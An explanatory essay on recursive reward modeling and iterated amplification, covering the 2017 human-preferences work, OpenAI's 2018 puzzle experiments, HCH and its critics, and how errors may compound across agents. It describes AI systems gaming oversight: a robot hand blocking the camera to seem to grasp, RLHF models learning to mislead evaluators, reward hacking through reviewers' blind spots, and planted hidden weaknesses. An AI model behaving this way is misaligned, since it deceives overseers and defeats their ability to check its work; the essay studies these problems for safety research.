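# Recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification

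## Training a system on work people cannot judge unaided

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge on their own. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from the AI company DeepMind, set out the proposal and described it as an instance of iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had tested iterated amplification at OpenAI on small algorithmic problems. In both schemes, people train a system on easier work, then use it as an assistant while they train another system for harder work. The new system learned to reproduce the assisted person's answers in OpenAI's experiments, whereas in DeepMind's proposal it learns to earn a high score from that person. The main question about the two schemes is how much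 this difference matters for safety.

Writing a research paper is a good example of the kind of task recursive reward modeling is meant for. To train a system to write papers, someone has to mark its attempts, and even experts are not very good at marking papers. The BMJ, a medical journal, once tested its own reviewers. Researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers on randomised trials, and the journal invited 607 reviewers to read them. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the average reviewer caught 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on* puts the averages for the three papers between 2.58 and 3.0, with more than 400 reviewers reading each one. Reviewers therefore missed about two thirds of the major errors. Training a system on reviewers' approval could also teach it to slip errors past them, which nobody had trained the papers'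 writers to do.

Checking a system's work can be hard even in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of mathematical results by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, and it revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Some results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), these cover only about 42% of the main results, so somebody has to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

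The volume of code makes long programs even harder to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. It is not clear that the code got worse. The number of changes that undid earlier ones grew more slowly than the total number of changes, but developers only undo the mistakes they notice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure on reviewers across several organizations and warns that tired reviewers skim changes or skip reviewing them.

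Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by the source of the training signal, which is whatever the learning algorithm uses to tell better behavior from worse. For the board game Go, a program can work out who won. For labeling images or driving well, a person can supply the signal. They call tasks such as setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's. Training on the eventual results is possible in principle, but if an economic policy is judged by several years of growth, a system that needs many trials will learn very slowly.

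### Copying a demonstrator or learning a score

A *policy* is the trained model viewed as a rule that maps its observations to its next action or output. In a video game, the policy maps recent screen images to a joystick movement, and in a chatbot it maps the conversation so far to the next words. The *overseer* is whoever supplies the training signal, which can be a person working alone or with AI assistants.

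The most direct way to learn from people is *imitation learning*. A person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the policy until it produces the same outputs in the same situations. Developers have often trained summarizing systems this way. A person writes a summary of a text, and the model learns to predict it word by word.

Imitation needs a demonstrator who can do the task. Leike and colleagues point out that training on demonstrations typically does not produce performance far above human level, because the person has to know nearly the best behavior already. Sometimes no demonstration is possible. For example, few people could show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move.

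*Reinforcement learning* does not require demonstrations. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes behavior that led to high total reward more likely. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. But most useful work has no score, and a person cannot grade each of the millions of actions that training requires.

*Reward modeling* gets around this by training a *reward model* and a policy. The reward model learns from a person's feedback to score behavior as that person would, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The person only has to recognize a good result. The learning algorithm handles what researchers call the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of many earlier actions brought that result about.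 For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected people's comparisons between summaries, trained a model to predict those preferences, and then trained a summarizer to get high scores from that model.

### The 2017 paper on human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, made reward modeling practical for modern neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing the policies the true score. A person watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

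Turning such choices into scores takes one formula. If r(a) is the reward model's total score for clip a, and r(b) its total for clip b, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the reward model scores clip a at 1.2 and clip b at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will pick clip a with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

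Training then penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks clip a, the penalty is about 0.31. If the person picks clip b, it is about 1.31, and training pulls the two scores closer together or reverses them. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of these penalties over all the comparisons. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

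This process runs in a loop. The policy produces new behavior, the person compares some of it, the reward model fits the new comparisons, and the policy trains against the updated scores. The person has to keep judging as the policy's behavior changes. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same volley endlessly.

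In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour to make. The policy practiced for about 70 simulated hours in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and found the resulting backflip less elegant.

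On a set of standard robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. This is a small example of the difficulty that both 2018 proposals were meant to address.

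People who had worked on this paper helped write both proposals. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei later wrote the paper on iterated amplification with Buck Shlegeris. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg co-wrote DeepMind's proposal with others.

### When the person can neither do the task nor judge it

Reward modeling is very well suited to training a backflip, which is hard to specify but easy to recognize. The method has serious difficulty with tasks where people cannot easily recognize a good result.

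Imitation learning is the first method to fail as tasks become too hard for people. A person who cannot prove a theorem has no proof to demonstrate, and a policy that copies the person's failed attempts will learn to fail in the same way. Reward modeling should work on harder tasks, assuming that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. But the reward model learns from the person's judgments of the behavior, which can be wrong.

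This already happened in the 2017 project, where the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object and evaluators watched through a camera. OpenAI reported that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to make the general point that people reward what they believe the system did. That belief can be wrong because the view is blocked. In their other example, an attempted proof, a person may see every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct.

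More feedback helps with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, and a 10% allowance for random answers is a sensible way to handle them. Neither fixes mistakes that reviewers share. Suppose that 73 of every 100 reviewers prefer a paper with a hidden flaw to a sound one because the flawed paper reads better. Under the formula above, the reward model that best fits their choices scores the flawed paper about one point higher. Ten times as many comparisons from the same reviewers would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward producing more papers with hidden flaws. This is one route to reward hacking, which means earning high reward through flaws in the reward instead of by doing what people intended.

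Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they tested how well people judged models' answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for reward modeling applied to chatbots. Subjects had a few minutes, typically three to ten, to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, the models were better at convincing the subjects but no better at the tasks. The rate at which subjects accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The subjects might well have done better with more time, but real reviewers are short of time too, and on a hard enough task no amount of time would be enough.

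The researchers made the evaluators better at overseeing the robot hand by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help them judge depth. A few lines are enough for a robot hand, but to judge a long program or a new proof, evaluators need a helper that can read it.

Both 2018 proposals take that helper from the training process itself. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to copies of the model as trained so far. In recursive reward modeling, agents from earlier rounds of training help the person evaluate the next agent. For the research paper, Leike and colleagues imagine a second agent that checks whether the first ran its experiments correctly and whether the paper reports the results accurately. The person uses that review when giving feedback. *Amplification* is any step like these that makes an overseer more capable by letting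 it use copies of an existing model or get help from one.

Whether assistance improves people's judgments has to be tested. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system's output with different kinds of support, and concludes that meaningful support is hard to provide when the system is usually but not always right. In the second study, one group researched a model's answers online, guided by the same model that had written them. A person in that position has to decide when to believe the assistant, and may be no better able to check it than to check the original work. Leike and colleagues address this by requiring the assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task being evaluated, so that people can train the assistant properly before anyone relies on it.

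## Iterated amplification by imitation: the 2018 experiments

In OpenAI's version of iterated amplification, a person splits a question among copies of the model and combines their replies into one answer. Christiano and colleagues then train the model to give that answer directly. This step is called *distillation* because it condenses the slow work of a person and several copies into one fast model.

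According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method requires a person with two abilities. The first is to do very small pieces of the task, such as deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The second is to break larger pieces into smaller ones. For example, a person can divide the defense of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, without being able to defend the whole network.

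### Estimating the pineapples in Denmark

Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of splitting with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. Their three subquestions are about the country's population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. The numbers below are made up, apart from the population.

In the first round, the model answers at random and can't help, so the person answers the small questions alone. These include how many people live in Denmark (about 6 million), how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year (perhaps two), and how long a pineapple stays in storage (perhaps a month). The model trains on these answers, and on answers to many other small questions, until it can answer such questions itself.

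In the second round, the person gets the pineapple question and writes the three subquestions. Three copies of the model return the answers 6 million, two, and one month. The person works out that Danes eat 12 million pineapples a year and that about a twelfth of these are in the country at any time, which makes 1 million. The model then trains on the original question paired with the answer "about 1 million", and learns to give that answer without subquestions. In a later round, somebody planning cold storage for all of Denmark's fruit could ask for the number of pineapples as one of many subquestions.

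Nobody checks the answer against an actual count of pineapples. If a copy puts the population at 60 million and the person doesn't notice the mistake, the combined answer is 10 million, and the model learns to say 10 million. The way the person splits questions and combines replies entirely determines what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues see this as the key difference from systems such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's training also alternates between a slow search and a fast network that learns from the search, but the rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside check that iterated amplification lacks.

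### The training loop

A person can't split millions of questions, so the researchers added a second model, which they called the human predictor. It learns to do the person's part of the work. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers a sample of questions with help from copies of the main model, and the system records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. The human predictor trains on these records, learning to write the subquestions and final answers that the person would write.
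3. The human predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with help from copies of the main model.
4. The main model trains on those questions and final answers, and learns to go straight from one to the other.

In the pineapple example, the human predictor has to learn to generate three questions and multiply, without needing any facts about Denmark. Christiano and colleagues therefore expected it to need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task from a person.

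The pineapple example uses two rounds for simplicity, but actual training has no separate rounds. As the main model improves, so does the overseer that relies on its copies, so the main model always has a slightly better target to learn from. The records also go out of date, because the human predictor has to combine replies from a model that keeps changing, so the system collects new ones throughout training. To keep training stable, the researchers gave the overseer an average of recent versions of the main model instead of the latest one.

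The finished model answers in a single step, without splitting the problem into subquestions, and may solve it in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. However, sensible subquestions during training do not guarantee that the model's own reasoning is sensible.

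### Five puzzles and a script in place of the person

In the experiments, a hand-written script, rather than a human, split the questions and combined the answers, and the human predictor learned to copy the script. The researchers used five puzzles with known solutions. In each, the main model had to answer questions about a large set of facts, such as a map of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links.

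| Task | Question | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many repeats of the same reshuffling? | Follow the item for half the repeats, then follow it for the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a long list of definitions? | Find the values of the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
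| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points that includes this one? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

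Wildcard search is the easiest task to follow. The pattern `0**1**` has four wildcards, so it matches 16 entries. To find their total, the script splits the pattern into `00*1**` and `01*1**`, which match eight entries each, and adds the totals for the two. Doing all the splitting by hand would take 15 such additions for this pattern and 63 for a pattern with six wildcards. The script does only one step, and copies of the main model supply the two totals.

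The script never has access to the whole puzzle either. It can look up single facts, such as whether two particular points are linked, and the results are always correct. The researchers had in mind tasks like finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, where one person may not be able to take in the whole document but can read any part of it.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers to the same puzzles, which took tens of millions of labeled examples. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the script, on the order of a thousand times fewer. It required less from the expert but roughly doubled the computation per question, because producing each training answer took several calls to both models.

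The main model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the model trained on correct answers. Christiano and colleagues plot accuracy on a separate set of test questions throughout training but do not list final percentages. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64, and the size increased only when the main model could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The overseer produced those answers, so this threshold measures agreement with the overseer rather than correctness.

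Errors can build up as questions get deeper. To follow an item through 40 reshufflings, the overseer asks one copy of the main model where the item is after 20 and another where it goes in the next 20. If each copy is right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the overseer is right about 98% of the time, and the main model then learns from the overseer's answers. Christiano and colleagues observed this pattern, with the overseer slightly less accurate at each level than the main model was one level down. The loss was small enough for training to work on these puzzles, which is encouraging, but the reshuffling questions go only a few levels deep at most.

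### What a script cannot test

The experiments show that a model can learn from an overseer built out of its own copies, without training on any correct answers to the larger questions. This was not obvious beforehand, because the process could have drifted or collapsed. But the researchers already knew a correct way to split every question, and they wrote it into the script. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier splits people would produce.

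The script also can't make the mistakes people make when they are tired or prefer a well-written answer to a correct one. On the shortest-path puzzle, it could even check part of the work. It tested whether the suggested first point was next to the starting point, and if not, it returned a question mark instead of a number. A person who hears that the average Dane eats two pineapples a year has no equally quick test. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether human overseers would catch bad replies or pass them on.

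The training questions are also difficult to choose. They have to include every kind of subquestion that might come up, or the copies will face questions unlike any they have trained on. Christiano and colleagues could arrange this for five puzzles, but for a real task they leave it to the system's designer.

They argue that people will nevertheless be able to split real tasks, and give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Usefulness can be split further into questions about particular routes and groups of riders, and cost into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something better than itself to learn from.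 The researchers point out that organizations often outperform individuals, but a transit agency's employees have years to learn the job, while each copy in this scheme may see only one small question.

### The limit of perfect imitation

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls iterated amplification *imitative amplification* when the model learns to imitate the overseer. The case for its safety starts from an idealized model that imitates perfectly. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

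HCH is in effect a very large tree of people. If it has ten levels, and each person works for one day and can put ten questions to the level below, the tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work. Asked what such a tree could do, Christiano guessed that, with the right person, it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity. He assumed that people could also pass along references to material they had not read in full, and added that most people are less optimistic. One reader objected that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

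The safety argument is that a perfectly trained model would give the same answers as HCH, and all the reasoning behind those answers is human because everything in HCH is a person answering a question. The developers choose the people and write their instructions. If those people, following those instructions, give safe and helpful answers as a group, then so will the model. Hubinger says that whether HCH is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, depends on which humans are in it and what policy they follow. He considers it a real concern that they might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, but developers can at least study and instruct people.

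Imitation is attractive because a perfect imitator writes only what the people in the tree would write. A model trained on scores instead searches for whatever a person will rate highly, and may find something no person would have written.

HCH may not always describe one particular set of answers. If every Hugh passes on his question unchanged, nobody works on it. The obvious fix is for each person to answer what they can and pass on only smaller questions. Likewise, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training by imitative amplification should in theory have only one possible end result if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the original.

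When questions can lead back to themselves, several sets of answers may be consistent with the definition, and some could be bad. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined an answer so persuasive that whoever reads it gives the same answer to the next person. A model that repeated this answer would still be imitating its overseer perfectly. Christiano accepted that such solutions could exist and said that someone would have to rule them out.

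One of OpenAI's scripts was circular. To find the first point on the shortest path, it asked copies of the model the same question, sometimes tried a random neighbor as an alternative, and kept whichever candidate was closer to the destination. Training still worked, presumably because the script could compare the candidates. That comparison would be harder for someone choosing between two economic policies.

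### Whether good parts make a good whole

The best-known criticism comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In 2018 he published *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky objects that a system can do things that none of its parts understand. If a crowd of decent people each carry out one step of a computer program by hand, their decency has no effect on the program, because none of them can tell what it is doing.

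Yudkowsky's test case is a method for training neural networks that takes real calculus to understand. He imagines workers who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day ends. He doesn't see how any number of them could design something with that method unless they were blindly following a procedure smarter than they are, in which case their good intentions would no longer protect anyone.

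Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search, and that amplification only works if the group can become more capable without such a search. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The five puzzles don't settle it, because the researchers picked tasks they already knew how to divide.

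Developers could tell the people in the tree never to run a procedure they don't understand. This would make the tree safer but might leave it unable to solve the hardest problems. Christiano's essay on HCH acknowledges that the more guarded the people are, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests and the less it can do. Hubinger also worries that some problems may need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce by splitting up the question.

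Groups can also fail through ordinary misunderstandings. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, imagines a group of agents trying to raise YouTube's revenue. Some decide to aim for more views, and others, who don't know what the views are for, raise the number by counting every view three times. The FAQ describes two possible remedies, which are to combine several unreliable answers into a more reliable one and to reduce the number of inputs that can make the whole group behave erratically. If three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The FAQ lists whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question.

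### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky is much more sympathetic to exact imitation. If developers train a system by rewarding it for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, an honest program earns the same reward as one that solves the cube and also secretly sends out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not have this problem, since it would have only the programmer's properties.

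But exact imitation is very hard. Yudkowsky points out that it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great player than one whose games an expert can't tell from that player's own. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly might have to be more capable than the person, and developers would already need a way to trust it. An imitation that merely looks right to human judges could differ from the person in any way the judges can't detect.

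Christiano agreed with most of this. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and he said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's workings could spot harmful side effects, and that other methods could find situations where the model was likely to fail. He considered both problems hard. The FAQ likewise calls it a misconception that his plan consists only of amplifying a model and imitating the result.

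This weakens the safety argument from HCH considerably. As Hubinger notes, the argument concerns a model with unlimited size, data and training time. It has little bearing on a model that gets most answers right and the rest wrong in unknown ways. Hubinger also separates whether HCH is a good thing to imitate from whether training produces a model that is really trying to imitate it. He suggests having the overseer periodically inspect the model for deception, but he isn't sure the overseer would catch a model that was hiding something.

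The 2018 experiments used supervised learning on the overseer's answers, which makes them a case of imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the model could also learn by other forms of imitation, or by reinforcement learning on a reward that the amplified overseer defines. They suspected that for many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximize it.

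## DeepMind's 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling

In November 2018, a month after OpenAI published its experiments, Leike and colleagues proposed a way to learn a reward from a person, called the user, who has AI assistants. They were interested in tasks that users struggle to judge. For example, machine code is too technical for most people to read, a company's computer network has too many parts, and a new gene in an ecosystem may take years to show its effects.

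### Each agent helps the user train the next

The user trains a sequence of agents (A1, A2, A3 and so on), each by reward modeling. A1's task is simple enough for the user to judge without help. The user then judges each later agent's work with help from the agent before it, so A1 helps evaluate A2, and A2 helps evaluate A3.

A(k−1) learns a different task from A(k). If A2 writes computer programs, A1 only has to help the user judge programs. It might look up relevant information, summarize a large amount of data, or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off from the evaluation. It might also explain what is going on inside A2's neural network.

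Leike and colleagues describe the agents one at a time because this is easier to follow, but they suggest that training them all together might work better. Each assistant would then practice on the kind of work it will have to evaluate, whereas an assistant that has seen only A2's clumsy early programs may be little help once A2 writes better ones. The agents could also share parts of one neural network, or be copies of a single model that play different roles, including opposing ones.

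### Grading a fantasy novel

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give it feedback, the user would have to read each novel in full. At 250 words a minute, a 150,000-word novel takes ten hours to read. The simulated backflip of 2017 took 900 comparisons, and comparing 900 pairs of novels would take 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work.

An assistant could reduce this a lot. Leike and colleagues suggest that it could summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess how well the prose flows. All of these tasks are simpler than writing a novel. Each concerns only one aspect of the book and requires much less text, and most educated people could do it. The training might go as follows:

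1. The user trains the assistant on its four tasks by reward modeling. To teach it to summarize plots, for example, the user might compare pairs of summaries of stories they have read.
2. The novel-writing agent produces two novels, and the assistant reports on the plot, language, characters and prose of each.
3. The user reads the reports, perhaps looks at some passages, and picks the better novel.
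4. A second reward model learns from many such choices to predict which novels the user would prefer with the assistant's help.
5. The novel-writing agent trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from this second reward model.

If the reports on a novel take five minutes to read, 900 comparisons take 150 hours instead of 18,000. The reward model reduces the work further, because it can score any number of novels without the user or the assistant. But if the assistant writes exciting summaries of dull books, the user will pick dull books, and the novel-writing agent will learn to write them.

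The research-paper example works the same way. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), a set of slides for a talk, turns it into a checklist. Assistants report whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. The user would approve a paper without proofs if it got three yeses and one "not applicable". This breaks a single verdict on a long paper into several narrower questions, though some of these are still hard. The BMJ's reviewers, for example, were bad at checking whether experiments were correct.

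Leike described a deeper version in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In his example, an agent designs a computer chip too complicated for an expert to understand. The user still knows which properties matter, such as speed and heat, and trains one helper agent to report on each. If the heat report is also too hard to judge, the user considers what would make it a good report and trains simpler helpers to check that. This continues down to tasks that a person can judge directly. Training starts with those tasks and works upward. At the top, a single reward model learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers.

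As the tree gets deeper, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to agents. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where managers evaluate the people who report to them and set their salaries, with help from other teams. The managers' bosses evaluate them by how well their teams do. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and gives instructions to the CEO. A company like this can do work that no single person could do or evaluate quickly. However, the comparison assumes that every employee is very competent, while in recursive reward modeling the user has to train every agent from scratch.

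### Learning intentions and judging results

The proposal assumes that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

The assumption about intentions comes from the observation that most people can work out what others want. Intentions are vague, but machine learning has done well with other vague concepts, such as whether an animal in a photograph looks like a cat or a dog. Leike and colleagues hope that a good enough reward model will deal with a class of problems at once by giving low scores to an agent that interferes with its off switch, causes needless damage along the way, or cheats when nobody is watching.

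Leike and colleagues argue briefly that a suitable reward exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves well, where a history is a full record of what the agent observes and does. If H isn't empty, the user could reward the agent every few steps if its history so far is in H, and give it nothing otherwise. The agent's best strategy is then to behave well. This argument is correct but doesn't help much in practice, because nobody can write down H. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, the reward model has to learn something close to this reward from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly in new situations. The agent then has to learn the behavior that earns the reward.

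The recursion depends more heavily on the assumption about evaluation. Leike explained why in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: if evaluating a system's work is easier than doing it, then helping with the evaluation is easier too. The assistant's own work should therefore be easier to judge, and so on down to tasks that people can judge alone.

Leike and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions. If a system answers that 8,633 is not prime, the user can only check this by working out the answer. Their solution is for the user to also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to come up with. Here the explanation could be that 8,633 is 89 times 97, and the user would only have to multiply.

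Assisted evaluation works well when the system can give a good explanation of its work. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes very well but struggles to explain its predictions to people. If it designs a new drug, users with equally capable assistants may still be unable to tell whether the drug is safe. Human trials would help but could miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike answers that the assistant can point out the lack of evidence and the user can reject the drug. This is safer than trusting the system, but it means giving up drugs that would have worked.

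The same essay gives several reasons to think evaluation is usually easier. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and customers can compare smartphones they could never build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

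Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 63% of the time, mostly on rejections, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. Committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw. The NeurIPS figures show that reviewers can give some useful feedback in a small fraction of the time it takes to write a paper, but not that the feedback is good enough to train a system that will look for whatever the reviewers miss.

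Leike accepts that evaluating something is sometimes harder than producing it. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data contains one. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it. He concludes that recursive reward modeling "won’t scale indefinitely". He thinks it only has to work long enough for people to use it to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. This is a much more modest goal than the 2018 paper's hope of a method that keeps working for systems far better than people.

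### What happens to whatever the user forgets

The user has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the user neglects some aspect of the outcome, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

The four reports on the fantasy novel, for example, leave out originality. An agent that copies a famous novel and changes the names would get excellent reports on plot, language, characters and prose. If the user didn't recognize the book, the reward model would learn to give such copies high scores. A human editor who forgets to check for originality will usually still get original manuscripts because most writers have other reasons not to copy, but the agent's training discourages copying only if it lowers the score.

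Forgetting an aspect of the outcome does the most damage when it trades off against one the user does evaluate. Suppose the user judges chip designs by speed and temperature but forgets about price. If doubling the price makes a chip 1% faster, training will favor the more expensive chip, then favor doubling the price again for another 1%, so the designs will keep getting more expensive.

Who writes the list is therefore very important. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he imagined a human expert writing it by hand, and that this would probably be enough for many tasks with three or five levels of helpers. Beyond that, people might not know how to divide up the evaluation at all. Agents could then propose the list, though he thought this was far in the future.

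Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent, A2, to propose a way to divide up the evaluation and another, A1, to name the aspects that division leaves out. For the novel, A2 might propose the original four reports, and A1 might object that none of them covers whether the story is new. The user then only has to recognize that originality matters, which is much easier than remembering to check it. This should catch many omissions, but not those that A1 also misses or that the user wrongly dismisses.

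They also suggest judging such lists by real-world results. A publisher could release the novels that score best and see whether readers like them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a somewhat similar system that trains one language model to split up tasks, solve the parts and write the criteria for grading them, and trains those criteria against verified outcomes. This is a sensible way to learn what to look for when reliable outcomes are available. It would be much harder for novels, and harder still for a new gene in an ecosystem, where waiting for the outcome is part of the problem.

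### Whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next

Even with a complete list, mistakes could pass from one agent to the next. If A1 gives bad advice, the user gives A2 bad feedback, and A2 may then give worse advice about A3. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up in this way. In 2019, Leike named this as one of two main questions about the method, along with whether reward modeling works well enough without recursion. He said that his team had not yet done much work on how errors build up.

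A simple formula shows what is at stake. The numbers are only an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Let e(k) be the share of the user's judgments that are wrong when training agent A(k), and suppose that

e(1) = 0.02 and e(k) = 0.02 + a × e(k−1).

The 0.02 stands for mistakes the user would make even with perfect help. The number a measures how strongly the previous agent's errors affect the new round. If a is 0.5, every two percentage points of error in one round add one percentage point in the next.

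| Round | Error if a = 0.5 | Error if a = 1 | Error if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20% | 51.9% |

With a = 0.5, the error settles at 4% however many agents the user trains. With a = 1.2, more than half of the user's judgments are wrong by round ten, and the formula soon becomes invalid because it gives an error above 100%. A user who only needs three rounds could perhaps tolerate either value. If the user's own mistakes fall from 2% to 1% but a stays at 1.2, the error in round ten is still about 26% and growing.

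There are reasons to expect a to be small. A user with several reports on the same novel can notice when they conflict. Leike and colleagues also suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. But a could be large, because the new agent trains on the flawed scores. For example, an assistant might miss a kind of plot hole that occurs in only 2% of novels. If novels with such holes are easier to write and score just as well, the novel-writing agent may start putting one in every book. This is a form of reward hacking, and it can make the assistant's mistake much more frequent.

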